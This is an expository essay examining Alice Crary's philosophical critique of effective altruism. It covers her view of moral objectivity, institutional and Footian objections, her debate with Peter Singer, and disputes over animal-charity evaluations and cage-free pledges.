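# Alice Crary's critique of effective altruism and longtermism

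## Alice Crary and her view of how values are known

Alice Crary is a moral philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York and a prominent critic of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. She thinks EA is based on a mistaken picture of moral thought and that people should abandon EA. Her criticism draws on a view of what values are and how people come to recognise them, which she set out in two books before writing about EA.

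According to her curriculum vitae (Crary 2026), Alice Crary wrote an undergraduate thesis on Wittgenstein at Harvard under Hilary Putnam and received her doctorate from Pittsburgh in 1999 under John McDowell. Her dissertation's title, "The Role of Feeling in Moral Thought", would also suit much of her later work. She joined the New School in 2000, taught at Oxford in 2018–19 and is still a visiting fellow of Regent's Park College there. She wrote *Beyond Moral Judgment* (2007) and *Inside Ethics* (2016).

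Crary's criticism of EA began among animal activists. At an animal law and policy summit in Miami in February 2020, sanctuary managers, vegan educators and others complained that EA-minded donors had cost them funding or pushed them away from their missions. Crary recalls in *Letter to a Young Philosopher* (2020) that the group decided each of them would write a letter to an imagined effective altruist. She presented part of hers to Oxford Public Philosophy on 11 June 2020 and published a fuller version, *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), in the journal *Radical Philosophy*. In 2023 she published an essay against longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority, and *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a collection on EA and animal advocacy that she edited with Carol Adams and Lori Gruen. She debated the philosopher Peter Singer on 10 July 2024 and called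 for an end to EA in her opening remarks (Crary, *Debate about Effective Altruism*, 2024). In a talk in Delft on 17 April 2026, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), she extended the argument to the AI industry.

### Effective altruism and consequentialism

EA takes its moral starting point from Singer's 1972 paper. If a man walks past a drowning child to avoid muddying his clothes, everyone agrees that he does something abhorrent. Singer asked what separates this man from a person in a rich country who spends money on luxuries when it could save a child thousands of miles away, since very little separates them if distance makes no moral difference.

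Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, built organisations around this thought. Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015) recounts their early history. Giving What We Can, founded in 2009, asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their future income, and 80,000 Hours, founded in 2011, advises them on careers. The name "effective altruism" also dates from 2011. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell and, for animals, Animal Charity Evaluators tell donors where their money will do the most good.

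To compare a cure for blindness with a drug for AIDS, an evaluator needs a common unit. MacAskill recommends one called the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in perfect health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as some fraction. On the scale Srinivasan reports, a year with untreated AIDS counts as 0.5, a year with AIDS on antiretroviral drugs as 0.9, and a year of blindness as 0.4. If the drugs improve five years of a patient's life and add five more, the gain is (0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5 QALYs. Curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 gains 0.6 × 50 = 30 QALYs, so the cure does more than four times as much good.

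The same reasoning applies to careers. MacAskill estimated in 2015 that a doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over 40 years. But if she turned the job down, someone else would probably take it and save most of them. If saving a life cost $3,400, a financier who gave $50,000 a year to a malaria charity could expect to save around 580 people whom nobody else would have saved. Effective altruists call this "earning to give." By the time Srinivasan wrote, MacAskill had stopped recommending the parts of banking that he thought did direct harm.

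Effective altruism (EA) looks like applied consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it brings about the best outcome. In particular, it looks like utilitarianism, which measures outcomes by wellbeing. EA's defenders say the resemblance is misleading. Richard Yetter Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, describes its philosophy as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". On this view, promoting the general welfare should be one of a person's central projects, and she may combine it with other duties, including a duty not to harm some people to help others.

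Crary leaves open whether an effective altruist must be a consequentialist. She objects to an assumption about moral knowledge, namely that moral reflection should be detached and dispassionate, and proceed from no particular person's standpoint. Utilitarians call this "the point of view of the universe", a phrase borrowed from Henry Sidgwick, and Crary also calls it a god's eye or Archimedean view. She finds it in EA's indifference to who receives the help, and in its confidence that a single judgement can identify where the most good lies. It is less clear that Chappell's trimmed-down version of EA needs the assumption, since someone could put the general welfare near the centre of her life and still think it takes a certain sensitivity to see how other people are faring.

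### Two ideas of objectivity

*Beyond Moral Judgment* begins with an old puzzle. When a woman judges a punishment cruel, she seems both to report how things are and to have a reason to stop the punishment. J. L. Mackie thought any property that could do both would be very strange, or "queer". Christopher Grau explains in *Critical Study of Beyond Moral Judgment, by Alice Crary* that most philosophers respond by either loosening the tie between moral judgement and motivation or settling for a weaker kind of objectivity. Crary instead rejects the assumption that creates the puzzle, that no fully objective property can bear directly on action.

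Crary traces the assumption to what she calls a narrower conception of objectivity, on which a feature is objective only if people could recognise it without relying on any of their own sensitivities. She calls this the abstraction requirement. Mass and the number of people in a room meet it, but cruelty, beauty and even colour do not. Crary defends a wider conception that drops the requirement and holds that some features of the world are real although only someone with the right sensibility can recognise them. This conception still distinguishes such features from the "merely subjective". For example, a man who finds every foreigner sinister is projecting rather than detecting something real about them.

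Her main argument for dropping the requirement comes from Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. A teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks a pupil to go on. The pupil continues correctly to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and insists that he is doing the same as before. The examples cannot refute him, because any finite run of numbers fits many rules. Stating the rule in words does not help either, since he can misread the words in the same way. He lacks a trained sense of what counts as going on in the same way. Arithmetic is about as objective as anything gets, yet people need trained dispositions to grasp it. So relying on such dispositions does not by itself stop a judgement from being objective. The *Hypatia* review *Alice Crary, Inside Ethics* finds the same line of argument in the later book, along with Wittgenstein's duck-rabbit, a drawing that viewers see as a duck or as a rabbit without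 any inference. Crary takes it to show that perception already involves concepts.

This argument only removes an obstacle. Even if knowing something can depend on having a certain sensibility, it does not follow that moral sensibilities give us knowledge. Arithmetic also differs from ethics in that nearly everyone who learns to add goes on in the same way. An opponent could accept everything Wittgenstein says about the pupil and reply that objectivity requires this convergence, even if it does not require abstraction.

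Crary draws on McDowell to extend the argument to ethics. He argued that the acts people call cruel may share no feature that someone outside the relevant outlook could recognise, so an outsider could not tell how the word applies to a new case. Crary also adopts his reply to the charge that moral justification is viciously circular because it appeals to further moral judgements. By her own account, she owes most to Cora Diamond, who denies that moral thought is one area of thought among others. In Crary's version, anyone who learns a language acquires a sense of what matters, and that sense shapes everything they say, even in sentences with no moral words. Grau thinks this uses "moral" too broadly, because people also acquire an aesthetic outlook with their language, and a view of what makes life meaningful is not yet a view of right and wrong.

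Diamond in turn drew on Iris Murdoch. The 2021 essay places Murdoch with G. E. M. Anscombe and Philippa Foot in a group of women who did philosophy at Oxford during and after the Second World War, and treats their work as a local tradition that EA's Oxford founders overlooked. Anscombe's "On Brute Facts" (1958) argues that if a grocer delivers the potatoes a customer ordered, in ordinary circumstances the customer simply owes him money. Foot's "Moral Arguments" (1958) makes a similar case about rudeness: once it is plain that behaviour gives offence by showing disrespect, nobody is free to deny that it is rude. Both papers argue against a gap between fact and value. Crary's view depends on the further idea that a person may have to change before she can see the fact at all, which comes more from Murdoch than from Anscombe or Foot.

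*Inside Ethics* extends the view to minds. According to its review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Crary holds that psychological categories already have an ethical side and cannot be reduced to physical terms, yet can be used to describe a life faithfully. She applies this to animals as well as human beings.

### What a neutral description leaves out

Suppose a junior engineer, the only woman in a meeting, presents a careful piece of work. A senior colleague smiles and says, "Very good. Did you do all that by yourself?" He has never asked a man that question, and she hardly speaks for the rest of the hour. A neutral description can include all of this. On Crary's view, it still leaves out that he demeaned her by treating her competence as a surprise, which is the main thing that happened.

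Somebody who understands what it is to demean a person can recognise new cases of it, even when they look nothing like the old ones. A man compliments a black colleague on being so articulate; another explains a paper to the woman who wrote it. These share no wording or gesture with the first remark, while the engineer's question, word for word, is kind when a grandfather puts it to a six-year-old. Like the pupil with his series of numbers, somebody who has only the neutral records, however long, cannot sort new cases, because only a person who cares how people stand with one another can see the likeness between them. This counts against the sceptic's view that the recorded facts are enough to make the remark demeaning and that the word "demeaning" only adds disapproval.

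Measuring wellbeing would not solve this problem, because it would capture the engineer's distress only if she felt any, and the remark could demean her even if she missed it or had long ago stopped minding. In her Oxford talk, Crary claimed more generally, as much feminist and anti-racist theory does, that abuses of this kind are not "indifferently open to view" and that only people with a sense of the suffering that systematic bias causes can recognize them. She argues that EA's detached method therefore cannot assess efforts at social change at all.

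The example partly supports her. A detached observer would probably never have found the pattern. But once somebody with the right sensibility has found it, she can teach others to recognise it, and they can count instances, compare workplaces and check whether a new policy helps. So even if a detached observer would at first miss much of what matters, it may still be measurable afterwards.

### When trained sensibilities disagree

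Two decent, experienced witnesses to the meeting might hear the same remark differently, one as condescension and the other as a clumsy attempt to give credit. If each has a trained sensibility, what settles their disagreement?

Crary leaves such questions, in words that Grau quotes, to "our ordinary, non-metaphysical ways of finding out how things are". The witnesses can question the engineer, recall what else he has said, and find out how he talks to junior men. One of them may then come to hear the remark differently. Crary counts this sort of persuasion as rational even when it works on the feelings, as long as the pattern it brings out helps people "make better sense of our moral lives". Grau objects that this does little to distinguish writing that rationally moves its readers from writing that manipulates them. The objection is serious because a good propagandist also offers readers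 a pattern that makes sense of their lives.

Training may even increase disagreement. Murdoch wrote that a person who deepens her grasp of a moral concept moves "onward into increasing privacy", and Crary too allows that mastery of a concept develops differently in different people. On Grau's reading, Murdoch could accept this because she had a Platonic faith that everyone whose understanding grows deep enough arrives at the same Good. Crary makes no such appeal, so two people could each become wiser by their own standards and disagree more than they did at the start.

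Chappell (2023), in *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, asks what a developed sensibility is supposed to perceive in the weave of the world, and answers, "Like, that EA funders should give her friends more money." He does not develop this jibe, but the argument behind it is easy to supply. If only people with the right sensibility can see values, and seeing them is the sign of that sensibility, then a critic who does not see them has shown only that he is badly trained.

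Crary makes a similar charge against her opponents. She argues in the 2021 essay that without any standpoint we lose the resources we need to recognise what matters, so we read into the detached view "whatever moral position we happen to favour". The way QALYs are measured gives her argument some support. Srinivasan notes that dialysis patients rate their own lives at 0.56, while people who do not need dialysis predict a rating of 0.39. Dialysis may be less bad than it looks, or the patients might have forgotten how much better life was without it. Someone has to choose which group's figure to use, and a detached view gives no basis for that choice.

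Still, the two charges are not equally strong. A reader who distrusts the 0.56 can replace it with 0.39 and recalculate, whereas a sensibility has no figure that an outsider can change. Crary can fairly reply that a calculation lets readers check only what somebody has put into it. If nobody thought to include the demeaning remark, checking the arithmetic will not reveal the omission.

The best answer to Chappell is a repair that Grau, a sympathetic critic, borrows from Jonathan Dancy. Dancy describes a kind of objectivity that works by addition, in which an inquirer steps back from her first view and forms a second that includes the first and its relation to the world, leaving nothing out. By that standard, each witness to the meeting must account for the other witness as well as the remark. Perhaps one of them has sat through fifty such remarks, or has a grudge against the man. A witness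 who says "I can see it and you can't" then has no authority until she has explained why the other person misses it and has considered whether her own interests, or her friends', might explain what she sees. Grau does not know whether Crary would accept this repair. It would also bring her closer to her opponents than she might like. Richard Pettigrew, in his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, suggests that many effective altruists seek a "view from everywhere", a sympathy that takes in everyone who suffers, rather than a view from nowhere.

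Grau's other suggestion fits Crary's view less well. Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope* tells how Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow Nation, led his people after the United States had overturned their way of life. Their old idea of courage no longer applied to anything they could do. On Lear's account, Plenty Coups thinned out the idea by removing what belonged only to the old life, until it could apply to the new one. This was moral progress through abstraction, and if abstraction can help people move from one moral outlook to another, it does not only hide values from them.

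Neither repair guarantees agreement, though consequentialists who disagree about what makes a life go well have no guarantee either. The problem is more serious for Crary when money is involved, because a funder with one grant to give and two experienced activists who see the case differently has to choose before they resolve their disagreement. As Grau reads it, *Beyond Moral Judgment* offers little guidance on how to make that choice.

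## The argument that "the most good" makes no sense

A donor with one grant to give will probably ask which use of it would do the most good. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary argues that this question is confused. She takes half of her argument from economists and political theorists, and the other half depends on her own view of how people recognise values. As a list of premises, it goes roughly like this:

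1. Effective altruists favour simple interventions with measurable short-term results, and neglect coordinated efforts to change the institutions that cause suffering.
2. They do so because they think moral reflection should be detached.
3. A detached person cannot recognise what matters morally, because values show themselves only to someone with the right sensibility.
4. Other people's welfare is one of several ends that a good person has, and it gives no outside standard for judging everything she does.
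5. Efforts to change society are efforts to change its norms, and their effects do not follow causal laws.

Crary concludes that talk of "the most good" makes no sense and that EA cannot assess efforts at social change at all. She does not number her premises, and she thinks they are strongest in combination, but some are much easier to accept than others.

### The institutional critique

The complaint that EA neglects institutions is older than Crary's essay. In his reply to Singer's *The Logic of Effective Altruism* (2015), the economist Angus Deaton wrote that development is a political problem rather than a financial or technical one, and that the aid industry often makes the politics worse. Emily Clough's *Effective altruism's political blind spot* (2015) explained why effective altruists might not notice this. They rely heavily on randomised controlled trials, which assign an intervention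 by chance to separate its effect from other causes, but often miss what a charity does to the public services around it.

Suppose the state runs a bad hospital for a whole district, and a charity opens good clinics in half the villages, chosen at random. The most influential families switch to the clinics and stop complaining about the hospital, which gets worse. In a trial that compares the two sets of villages, children near the clinics will be healthier. The comparison may even exaggerate the clinics' benefit, because children in the other villages now have a worse hospital.

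Iason Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), adds that trials suit projects that researchers can repeat across hundreds or thousands of people or villages, but not a national campaign. When he wrote, all but one of the top charities that GiveWell and Giving What We Can recommended treated neglected tropical diseases, which researchers had studied in many trials. He suspects that effective altruists overlooked campaigning because it is hard to test this way, though he thinks the movement deserves support. The philosopher Brian Leiter calls the institutional critique "the really decisive one".

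Its empirical claims are open to dispute. Agnes Binagwaho, then Rwanda's health minister, replied to Deaton in *Angus Deaton's Cartoonish Moral Calculus* (2015) that her country, working with outside funders, had given all its citizens access to health insurance and cut maternal mortality at an unprecedented rate. Rwanda's success is some evidence against Deaton's claim, made in a podcast discussion with Julia Galef, that giving aid from outside is "almost always a mistake", though one country's success cannot show that aid is usually harmless to public services.

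Effective altruists mostly reply that they can accommodate the criticism. Brian Berkey (2017) argues in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* that no plausible version of it conflicts with EA's core commitments. EA recommends reforming institutions if that would do more good than handing out bed nets, and some effective altruists already work on criminal justice in the United States. Jeff Sebo and Singer similarly say that EA should take coordinated action seriously and look to history and political theory for ways to measure it. Berkey also points out a drawback of reform that the critics seldom discuss. It takes so long that many of the people it helps will not be those who are poor today, so a donor who switches to it gives up nearly certain help for today's poor.

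Crary grants that this reply is partly right, but she thinks it leaves open the philosophical question of whether causal effects are the right standard for judging attempts to change society.

### Williams and the view from everywhere

The philosophical critique usually begins with Bernard Williams. His best-known example, from 1973, is George, a chemist with a young family and no job. A colleague can get him a post developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the post and push the work ahead faster. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, using much the same reasoning that MacAskill applies to the doctor whom somebody else would replace. Williams objected that this attacks George's integrity, because it treats the convictions he has built his life around as one more item to weigh.

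Effective altruists tend to hear this as self-indulgent advice to keep one's hands clean even when that is the wrong thing to do. Crary lists Singer, Berkey and Jeff McMahan among those who read Williams this way. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), McMahan calls the commentaries of EA's philosophical critics "derisive and contemptuous in tone yet weak in argument".

On Crary's reading, if George stepped back from all his convictions, he would have no way to recognise what is so terrible about making nerve gas. She thinks the threat to his integrity is beside the point. She notes that Williams drew on the women philosophers of wartime Oxford, and she admits that it is hard to find a critic of EA who states the point precisely enough to exclude the usual reading. Her version still leaves open what to do when two people with trained sensibilities disagree. It also assumes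 that effective altruists really are detached.

Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, denies this in his review of the 2023 collection. He criticises a chapter by Carol Adams about Singer's decision to pay for the care of his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. Singer told an interviewer in 1999 that this was "probably not the best use you could make of my money". Adams thinks he was right to pay and wrong to disown the decision. Pettigrew, who watched his own grandmother suffer in a nursing home for ten years, calculates that five years of care at £800 a week costs about £200,000, which effective altruists predict would prevent the deaths of fifty children. He thinks Singer was perhaps entitled to spend the money on his mother, but that anyone could understand why the figures troubled him.

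In Pettigrew's experience, effective altruists feel about strangers what most people feel only about those close to them. They calculate because they cannot afford to help everyone they care about. This "view from everywhere" does not require strict impartiality, since a son could give his mother's comfort many times the usual weight and still find that fifty deaths outweigh it.

This works better as a reply to the charge that effective altruists are cold than as a reply to Crary. She could agree that they feel a great deal and still think they are wrong about how anyone knows what matters. But Pettigrew's example is a problem for her too. He knows what good care is worth because he saw his grandmother go without enough of it, and he can still divide £200,000 by fifty and get £4,000 a child. Since a person can learn what matters from close experience and then do a calculation, Crary needs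 a reason to think the calculation itself is confused.

### Foot on good states of affairs

Crary finds this argument in Philippa Foot's "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985). Foot thought people find utilitarianism hard to abandon, even when they reject its conclusions, because they cannot see how it could ever be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. But as Alex Voorhoeve explains in *The Grammar of Goodness*, Foot was wary of assuming that the question "How good is this state of affairs?" makes any sense. A benevolent person wants others to fare well, so she has a use for the phrase "a good state of affairs", and she finds this end, in the words Crary quotes, "within morality, forming part of it, not standing outside it".

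Suppose a woman owes her gardener £400 and could send the money to a malaria charity instead. A consequentialist might tell her to pay the gardener, perhaps because broken agreements do damage in the long run, but he must still count the missing bed nets as a loss. Crary denies that the result is morally worse in any way. A good person also aims to give people their due. When the woman is right to act on that aim, the result is simply "morally best", and there is no further scale on which it ranks lower.

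An effective altruist can accept all of this and ask what the woman should do with her next £400, which she owes to nobody and wants to spend on helping strangers. EA may need only an answer to that question. Daniel Weltman's review of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* describes EA as the view that people have reason to prefer a charity that will help five people to an otherwise equivalent one that will help one. This view ranks options within benevolence, where Crary allows that talk of good states of affairs makes sense. Chappell's trimmed-down version of EA lets the woman pay the gardener first. Roger Crisp and Theron Pummer's *Effective Justice* (2020) even describes a possible movement that would promote justice as effectively as limited resources allow.

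Foot did not think that her argument counted against organised aid. According to the memoir *Philippa Ruth Foot*, she called the aid charity Oxfam one of the continuous threads in her life, and in her eighties she spent a month visiting its work in India. Oxfam has to choose whom to help. Its chief executive, Mark Goldring, said in 2016 that it should not work only where schooling is cheap, such as Bangladesh, because that would abandon the children of South Sudan. Chappell replies with a hypothetical case in which the money that educates 100 children in South Sudan could instead educate 1,000 in Bangladesh, so choosing South Sudan leaves 900 more children without schooling. Both options help strangers, so Foot's argument does not rule out comparing them.

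It is less clear that benevolence supplies only one ranking. Gabriel imagines a donor who can fund either of two programmes. One lifts literate men in cities out of poverty and raises total welfare more. The other works mainly with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who need help most but gain less from it. The donor cannot work out from benevolence alone how much extra weight to give the worst off. Gabriel suggests that evaluators publish different recommendations for donors with different values, which seems sensible. EA would then have several scales for measuring help and no single answer to what does the most good.

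### Social change and causal laws

Crary's composite critique combines her institutional and philosophical critiques. She argues that EA neglects social change because of its detached moral standpoint, so better tools would not help. On this view, effective altruists concentrate on simple interventions because their picture of morality looks plausible only in those cases.

Crary draws support from Peter Winch and other philosophers of social science, who hold that people cannot identify an action without understanding the norms that make it that action. For example, a raised hand may be a vote, a bid or a greeting, and a film of it would not show which. Efforts at social change aim to alter such norms. Crary writes that the effects of these efforts are "far from obeying merely causal laws" and belong to "the unpredictable realm of politics".

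The step from norms to measurement is hard to follow. People who can recognise votes or demeaning remarks can also count them. Nor does measuring an effect require a general law. Historians argue about how far the suffragettes brought forward votes for women without relying on one, and a trial of bed nets yields only an average effect in certain villages at a certain time. Unpredictability may be a better reason to distrust the estimates, but it is also a problem for activists, who have to decide which campaigns to join.

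Chappell argues that if a critic's total evidence suggests that working for systemic change is a better bet than the safer alternatives, EA's principles endorse it, and if it doesn't, she has no basis for thinking it the better option. He counts any kind of evidence, so someone who believes that civil rights activism greatly improved society can cite that record in favour of similar activism today. Crary and her co-editors had written that EA-style metrics cannot quantify historical injustices. Chappell answers that effective altruists already make very rough estimates of how bad human extinction would be, and he sees no reason why the harms of racism should be harder to estimate.

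A critic can escape the dilemma by refusing to compare bets. She might join a campaign because she owes it to the people a law has wronged, however unlikely the campaign is to succeed, and Foot's account leaves room for that. But Crary does not consistently refuse. She complains that effective altruists fail to capture how *effective* such work is. That is a claim about results, so Chappell can ask for her evidence.

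Still, his dilemma concerns EA's principles, and a funder with excellent principles may never talk to an organiser. Pettigrew says that radical movements often build small versions of the society they want, such as communes, and suggests that effective altruists could look for evidence in how these turn out. He thinks reformers and revolutionaries can both be rational on present evidence, because they start from different probabilities.

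### The debate with Singer

Crary and Singer spent much of their 2024 debate, Open to Debate's *Does the Effective Altruism Movement Get Giving Right?*, on what counts as evidence. Singer described how researchers might test bed nets by giving them to a randomly chosen half of a group of villages, comparing child deaths from malaria, and checking how many people used the nets for fishing. He contrasted this with the PlayPump, a merry-go-round meant to pump water while children played on it. Nobody had studied how long children would want to play, and when the children lost interest, women had to push it themselves.

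Crary replied that she had no quarrel with randomised trials and called them something like the "gold standard" for aid. But she argued that a good trial does not guarantee that a programme will work elsewhere, and that specialists in development and public health knew this before GiveWell's founders, who had no experience of philanthropy, began ranking charities. She concedes more than she needs to, since Deaton (2019), in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, denies that trials are a gold standard at all. Singer said that trials were not the only kind of evidence.

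By then their positions were close, and Crary asked what still made EA distinctive. She argued that if effective altruists now consult experienced professionals and admit many kinds of evidence, they are doing what others did before them. Singer answered that before GiveWell no organisation had rated charities by their impact on the ground. He welcomed Crary's wish for "a bigger tent" with room for grassroots work, and she replied that a movement that broad was no longer EA. The disagreement is partly about what counts as EA. Gabriel distinguishes a thin version, in which people should do the most good they can and use evidence, from a thick version that adds welfare as the measure of good and a scientific method. Crary's objections mostly apply to the thick version. Under the thin version, donors should still compare causes with one another, which few did before.

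Chappell, who was in the audience, asked each speaker about the moral risk of being wrong. Singer said he sometimes worried that Deaton was right that aid lets governments neglect their people's healthcare, though he would want very strong evidence before stopping aid. That standard is hard to meet if, as Clough argues, the usual trials are bad at detecting this effect.

Chappell asked Crary whether she worried about discouraging people from giving effectively. He had written in 2023 that a critic who deters one donor from giving $50,000 a year causes about ten deaths a year, since GiveWell's top charities save a child's life for about $5,000. Nobody has measured how many donors Crary has deterred or what they did with the money instead. Crary did not address the risk. She said the question presupposed too narrow an idea of effectiveness, one that leaves out, for example, women campaigning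 against laws that dispossess them when they divorce or are widowed.

### A campaign over a widow's field

An effective altruist could try to estimate the value of such a campaign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 women a year each lose property worth $1,000. A campaign costing $500,000 raises the chance of a new law by five percentage points. The law would otherwise come ten years later, and the courts enforce it half the time. The expected value of the property the women keep is then 20,000 × $1,000 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = $5 million, or ten dollars for every dollar spent. If the campaign raises the chance by only half a point, the return falls to one dollar. No trial can measure how much the campaign would raise the chance, so an evaluator would have to estimate it from similar campaigns elsewhere and from people who know the country's courts and politicians, including the women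 themselves. Singer said in the debate that effective altruists may back something unlikely to succeed if the expected value is high enough. Crary answered that she had never seen them pay attention to movements such as the protests at Standing Rock.

The sum also leaves out who has a right to what. When a widow keeps her field, her husband's brothers do not get it, and their loss has to be subtracted from her gain in welfare. If the brothers are much richer than she is, most of the gain remains, because a field matters more to someone who has nothing else. If they are just as poor, the total may hardly change. Crary can say that the brothers had no right to the field, so their disappointment does not cancel the widow's claim. Singer, whom Gabriel quotes on this, says effective altruists tend to value justice for its effects on welfare, so he would have to look for some further benefit, such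 as security for other wives.

Chappell's version of EA can treat the widow's right as a separate reason to help her. A donor with $500,000 could pay for the campaign or save about a hundred children at $5,000 each. Foot's argument explains why the women might have a stronger claim on the donor than the welfare tally alone would give them, but it does not make the number of children irrelevant.

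## Animal advocacy and the charge of moral corruption

Crary's main example of EA in practice is its effect on animal advocacy. She and Singer both think factory farming is a moral disaster, but they disagree about why animals matter and which organisations deserve funding.

### Why animals matter

Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) starts from the capacity to suffer. If a pig and a person would suffer equally, he gives their suffering equal weight. He treats killing separately because he thinks it matters whether a creature is aware of itself and its future. The legal scholar Gary Francione objects in Oxford Public Philosophy's *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism* that Singer therefore cannot say with confidence that it is wrong to kill most animals painlessly after reasonably pleasant lives.

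Philosophers call this approach moral individualism, the view that how people should treat a creature depends on that creature's own capacities. Crary rejects it in *Inside Ethics*, where she holds that human beings and animals matter simply as the kinds of creatures they are. Nurses who dress a woman with advanced dementia as a clown for a party humiliate her, even if she notices nothing. On Crary's view, people can fail to respect an animal in a similar way. If slaughterhouse workers put a hat on an unconscious pig and pose for photographs, they wrong the pig, even though it feels nothing. Singer could object that such jokes make the workers crueller to other pigs, but he would find it hard to say that they had wronged the unconscious one.

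*Animal Crisis* (2022), which Crary wrote with the philosopher Lori Gruen, adds a political argument. Crary and Gruen think animal ethics has focused on how individuals treat animals and neglected the institutions that make cruelty profitable and also harm vulnerable people.

This view explains more wrongs than Singer's does, but it gives a donor less guidance. Someone who can help either one pig or a thousand hens learns little from hearing that a pig matters as a pig, since each hen matters as a hen. Singer's view at least suggests how to compare the two. Animal Charity Evaluators, which Singer advises, similarly compares approaches by how much animal suffering they can prevent or reduce, according to its *How We Evaluate Charities*.

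### The evaluator's recommendations

In 2019 the evaluator gave one of its two highest ratings to nine groups, at least eight of which, by Crary's count, worked on farmed animals. Six of those eight, she writes in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, mainly sought welfare improvements within industrial farming. The other two, the Good Food Institute and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, were trying to change the system. She attributes the emphasis on welfare reforms to a bias towards what is easy to measure. The evaluator said on its website that it was more confident in its assessments of the short-term effects of welfare reforms than of the long-term effects of systemic change.

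Crary does not dispute the evaluator's reason for concentrating on farms, which is that people kill 3,400 farm animals for every dog or cat that shelters put down, yet charities that help farm animals receive a small fraction of donations. Her count of groups also makes the ratings look more lopsided than they were. The evaluator's announcement, which Giving Compass shared, listed the Good Food Institute among its four top charities. Counting groups also cannot show that reform was the worse choice.

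The evaluator's later choices give some support to both sides. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations* (2025) lists ten groups, of which six mainly seek better conditions for farmed animals, three try to change what people eat, and one studies the welfare of wild animals. Some of this work is plainly political. The evaluator credits the Danish group Dansk Vegetarisk Forening with influencing about $65 million of government spending on plant-based food, and it praises the Brazilian group for winning a seat on the national food security council. These recommendations would be hard to explain if EA could not assess efforts at social change at all, as Crary's composite critique holds.

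The 2026 evaluation round fits her account better. Mak (2026) explains in *Announcing the Charities Under Evaluation in 2026* that the evaluator chose not to reassess the Good Food Fund, which trains chefs and runs an annual food summit in China. One reason was a new requirement for "more measurable shifts in outcomes" from charities that work in unpredictable environments. The evaluator also requires a minimum revenue, which it uses as a sign that applicants could put more money to good use. This excludes the smallest grassroots groups before the evaluator looks at their work.

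By November 2026 the list had shrunk to eight, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Greatest Needs Fund Matching Challenge*, and the Danish group was no longer on it. At least five of the eight mainly pursue welfare reforms. The newcomer, Greener by Default, persuades hospitals, stadiums and universities to make plant-based meals the standard option.

### Whether companies keep their pledges

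Many of the reforms are pledges by companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In the Open to Debate discussion, Crary said, without giving a figure, that companies often did not meet these pledges. Singer recalled a recent study, which he did not name, in which over 90% of companies had kept their pledges on caged hens and on stalls too narrow for a sow to turn around in.

The evaluator's 2025 announcement gives no overall rate either, but it shows how much follow-up the pledges need. The Humane League was pressing 129 American companies to honour theirs. It had also approached 123 global companies, most of which were talking to it and reporting progress. In Turkey, campaigners had helped Migros, a large supermarket chain, to reach 45% cage-free egg sales. This makes it unlikely that companies would have kept so many pledges if campaigners had stopped after the announcements, but it does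 not refute Singer, since companies under pressure may still be within their deadlines.

A compliance rate based on the number of companies can also mislead. Suppose 100 companies make the pledge. Ninety-two are small hotels and caterers that keep it and together buy a fifth of the eggs, and eight are supermarkets that break it and buy the rest. Singer would be right that over 90% of the companies kept their pledges, and Crary would be right that most of the hens were still in cages. A donor needs to know how many hens left cages because of the campaign.

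Crary grants that reforms can lessen many animals' pain and might even hasten the end of the industry. But she also worries that, even if companies keep every pledge, reforms might prolong the industry because they accept its underlying principles. Suppose factory farming would otherwise last 40 more years, and a cage-free hen suffers 60% as much as a caged one. If the number of hens stays the same, the reform does more harm than good only if it makes the industry last more than about 67 years in total (40 ÷ 0.6). If the cage-free hen suffers 90% as much, 45 years would be enough. Crary's worry is therefore much stronger for small reforms than for large ones.

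Crary gives no evidence that reforms prolong the industry. Francione points out that countries have had animal welfare laws for about 200 years and people now use more animals than ever. But population and incomes have also grown enormously, and that growth would probably have increased meat-eating under any laws.

### *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*

The collection that Crary edited with Adams and Gruen has seventeen chapters by philosophers and activists, and Weltman counts eleven that focus on animal ethics. The book barely covers EA's work for people alive today, though it has a short coda on longtermism.

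One of its best arguments concerns eggs in India, where many hens still roam freely all their lives. The chapter "Animal Advocacy's Stockholm Syndrome" argues that cage-free campaigns there direct middle-class city shoppers towards eggs from cage-free factory farms, which are only slightly better than ordinary factory eggs and far worse than traditional ones. If a shopper would otherwise have bought traditional eggs, the campaign immediately makes things worse for hens. Chappell, whose review is otherwise scathing, calls this by far the most constructive chapter. An effective altruist can also accept this objection without giving up anything, because it concerns a campaign's bad results.

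Brenda Sanders writes about vegan outreach in Black neighbourhoods in the United States. She and Simone de Lima, who writes about Brazil, argue that campaigns for meat substitutes will fail to reach many poor communities, because people there cannot afford the products and live far from the shops that sell them. Crary's essay describes vegan groups that work through churches, markets and fairs instead. An evaluator could easily undervalue this work, because counting leaflets is simpler than finding out what a year of conversations at a market stall has changed.

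Pettigrew accepts that members of a community often have useful knowledge about what is likely to work there, but he rejects the stronger suggestion, which he finds in some of the chapters, that this knowledge makes other evidence less necessary. The causes of social change are obscure, he argues, even to people who live among them and suffer from them. Sanders can tell a funder that the nearest shop has no vegan burgers, but somebody would have to ask the people at her stall a year later to learn how many still eat less meat. Weltman also finds it unclear how effective Sanders thinks her own work is, so a reader cannot tell whether Sanders rejects EA's principles or only its estimates.

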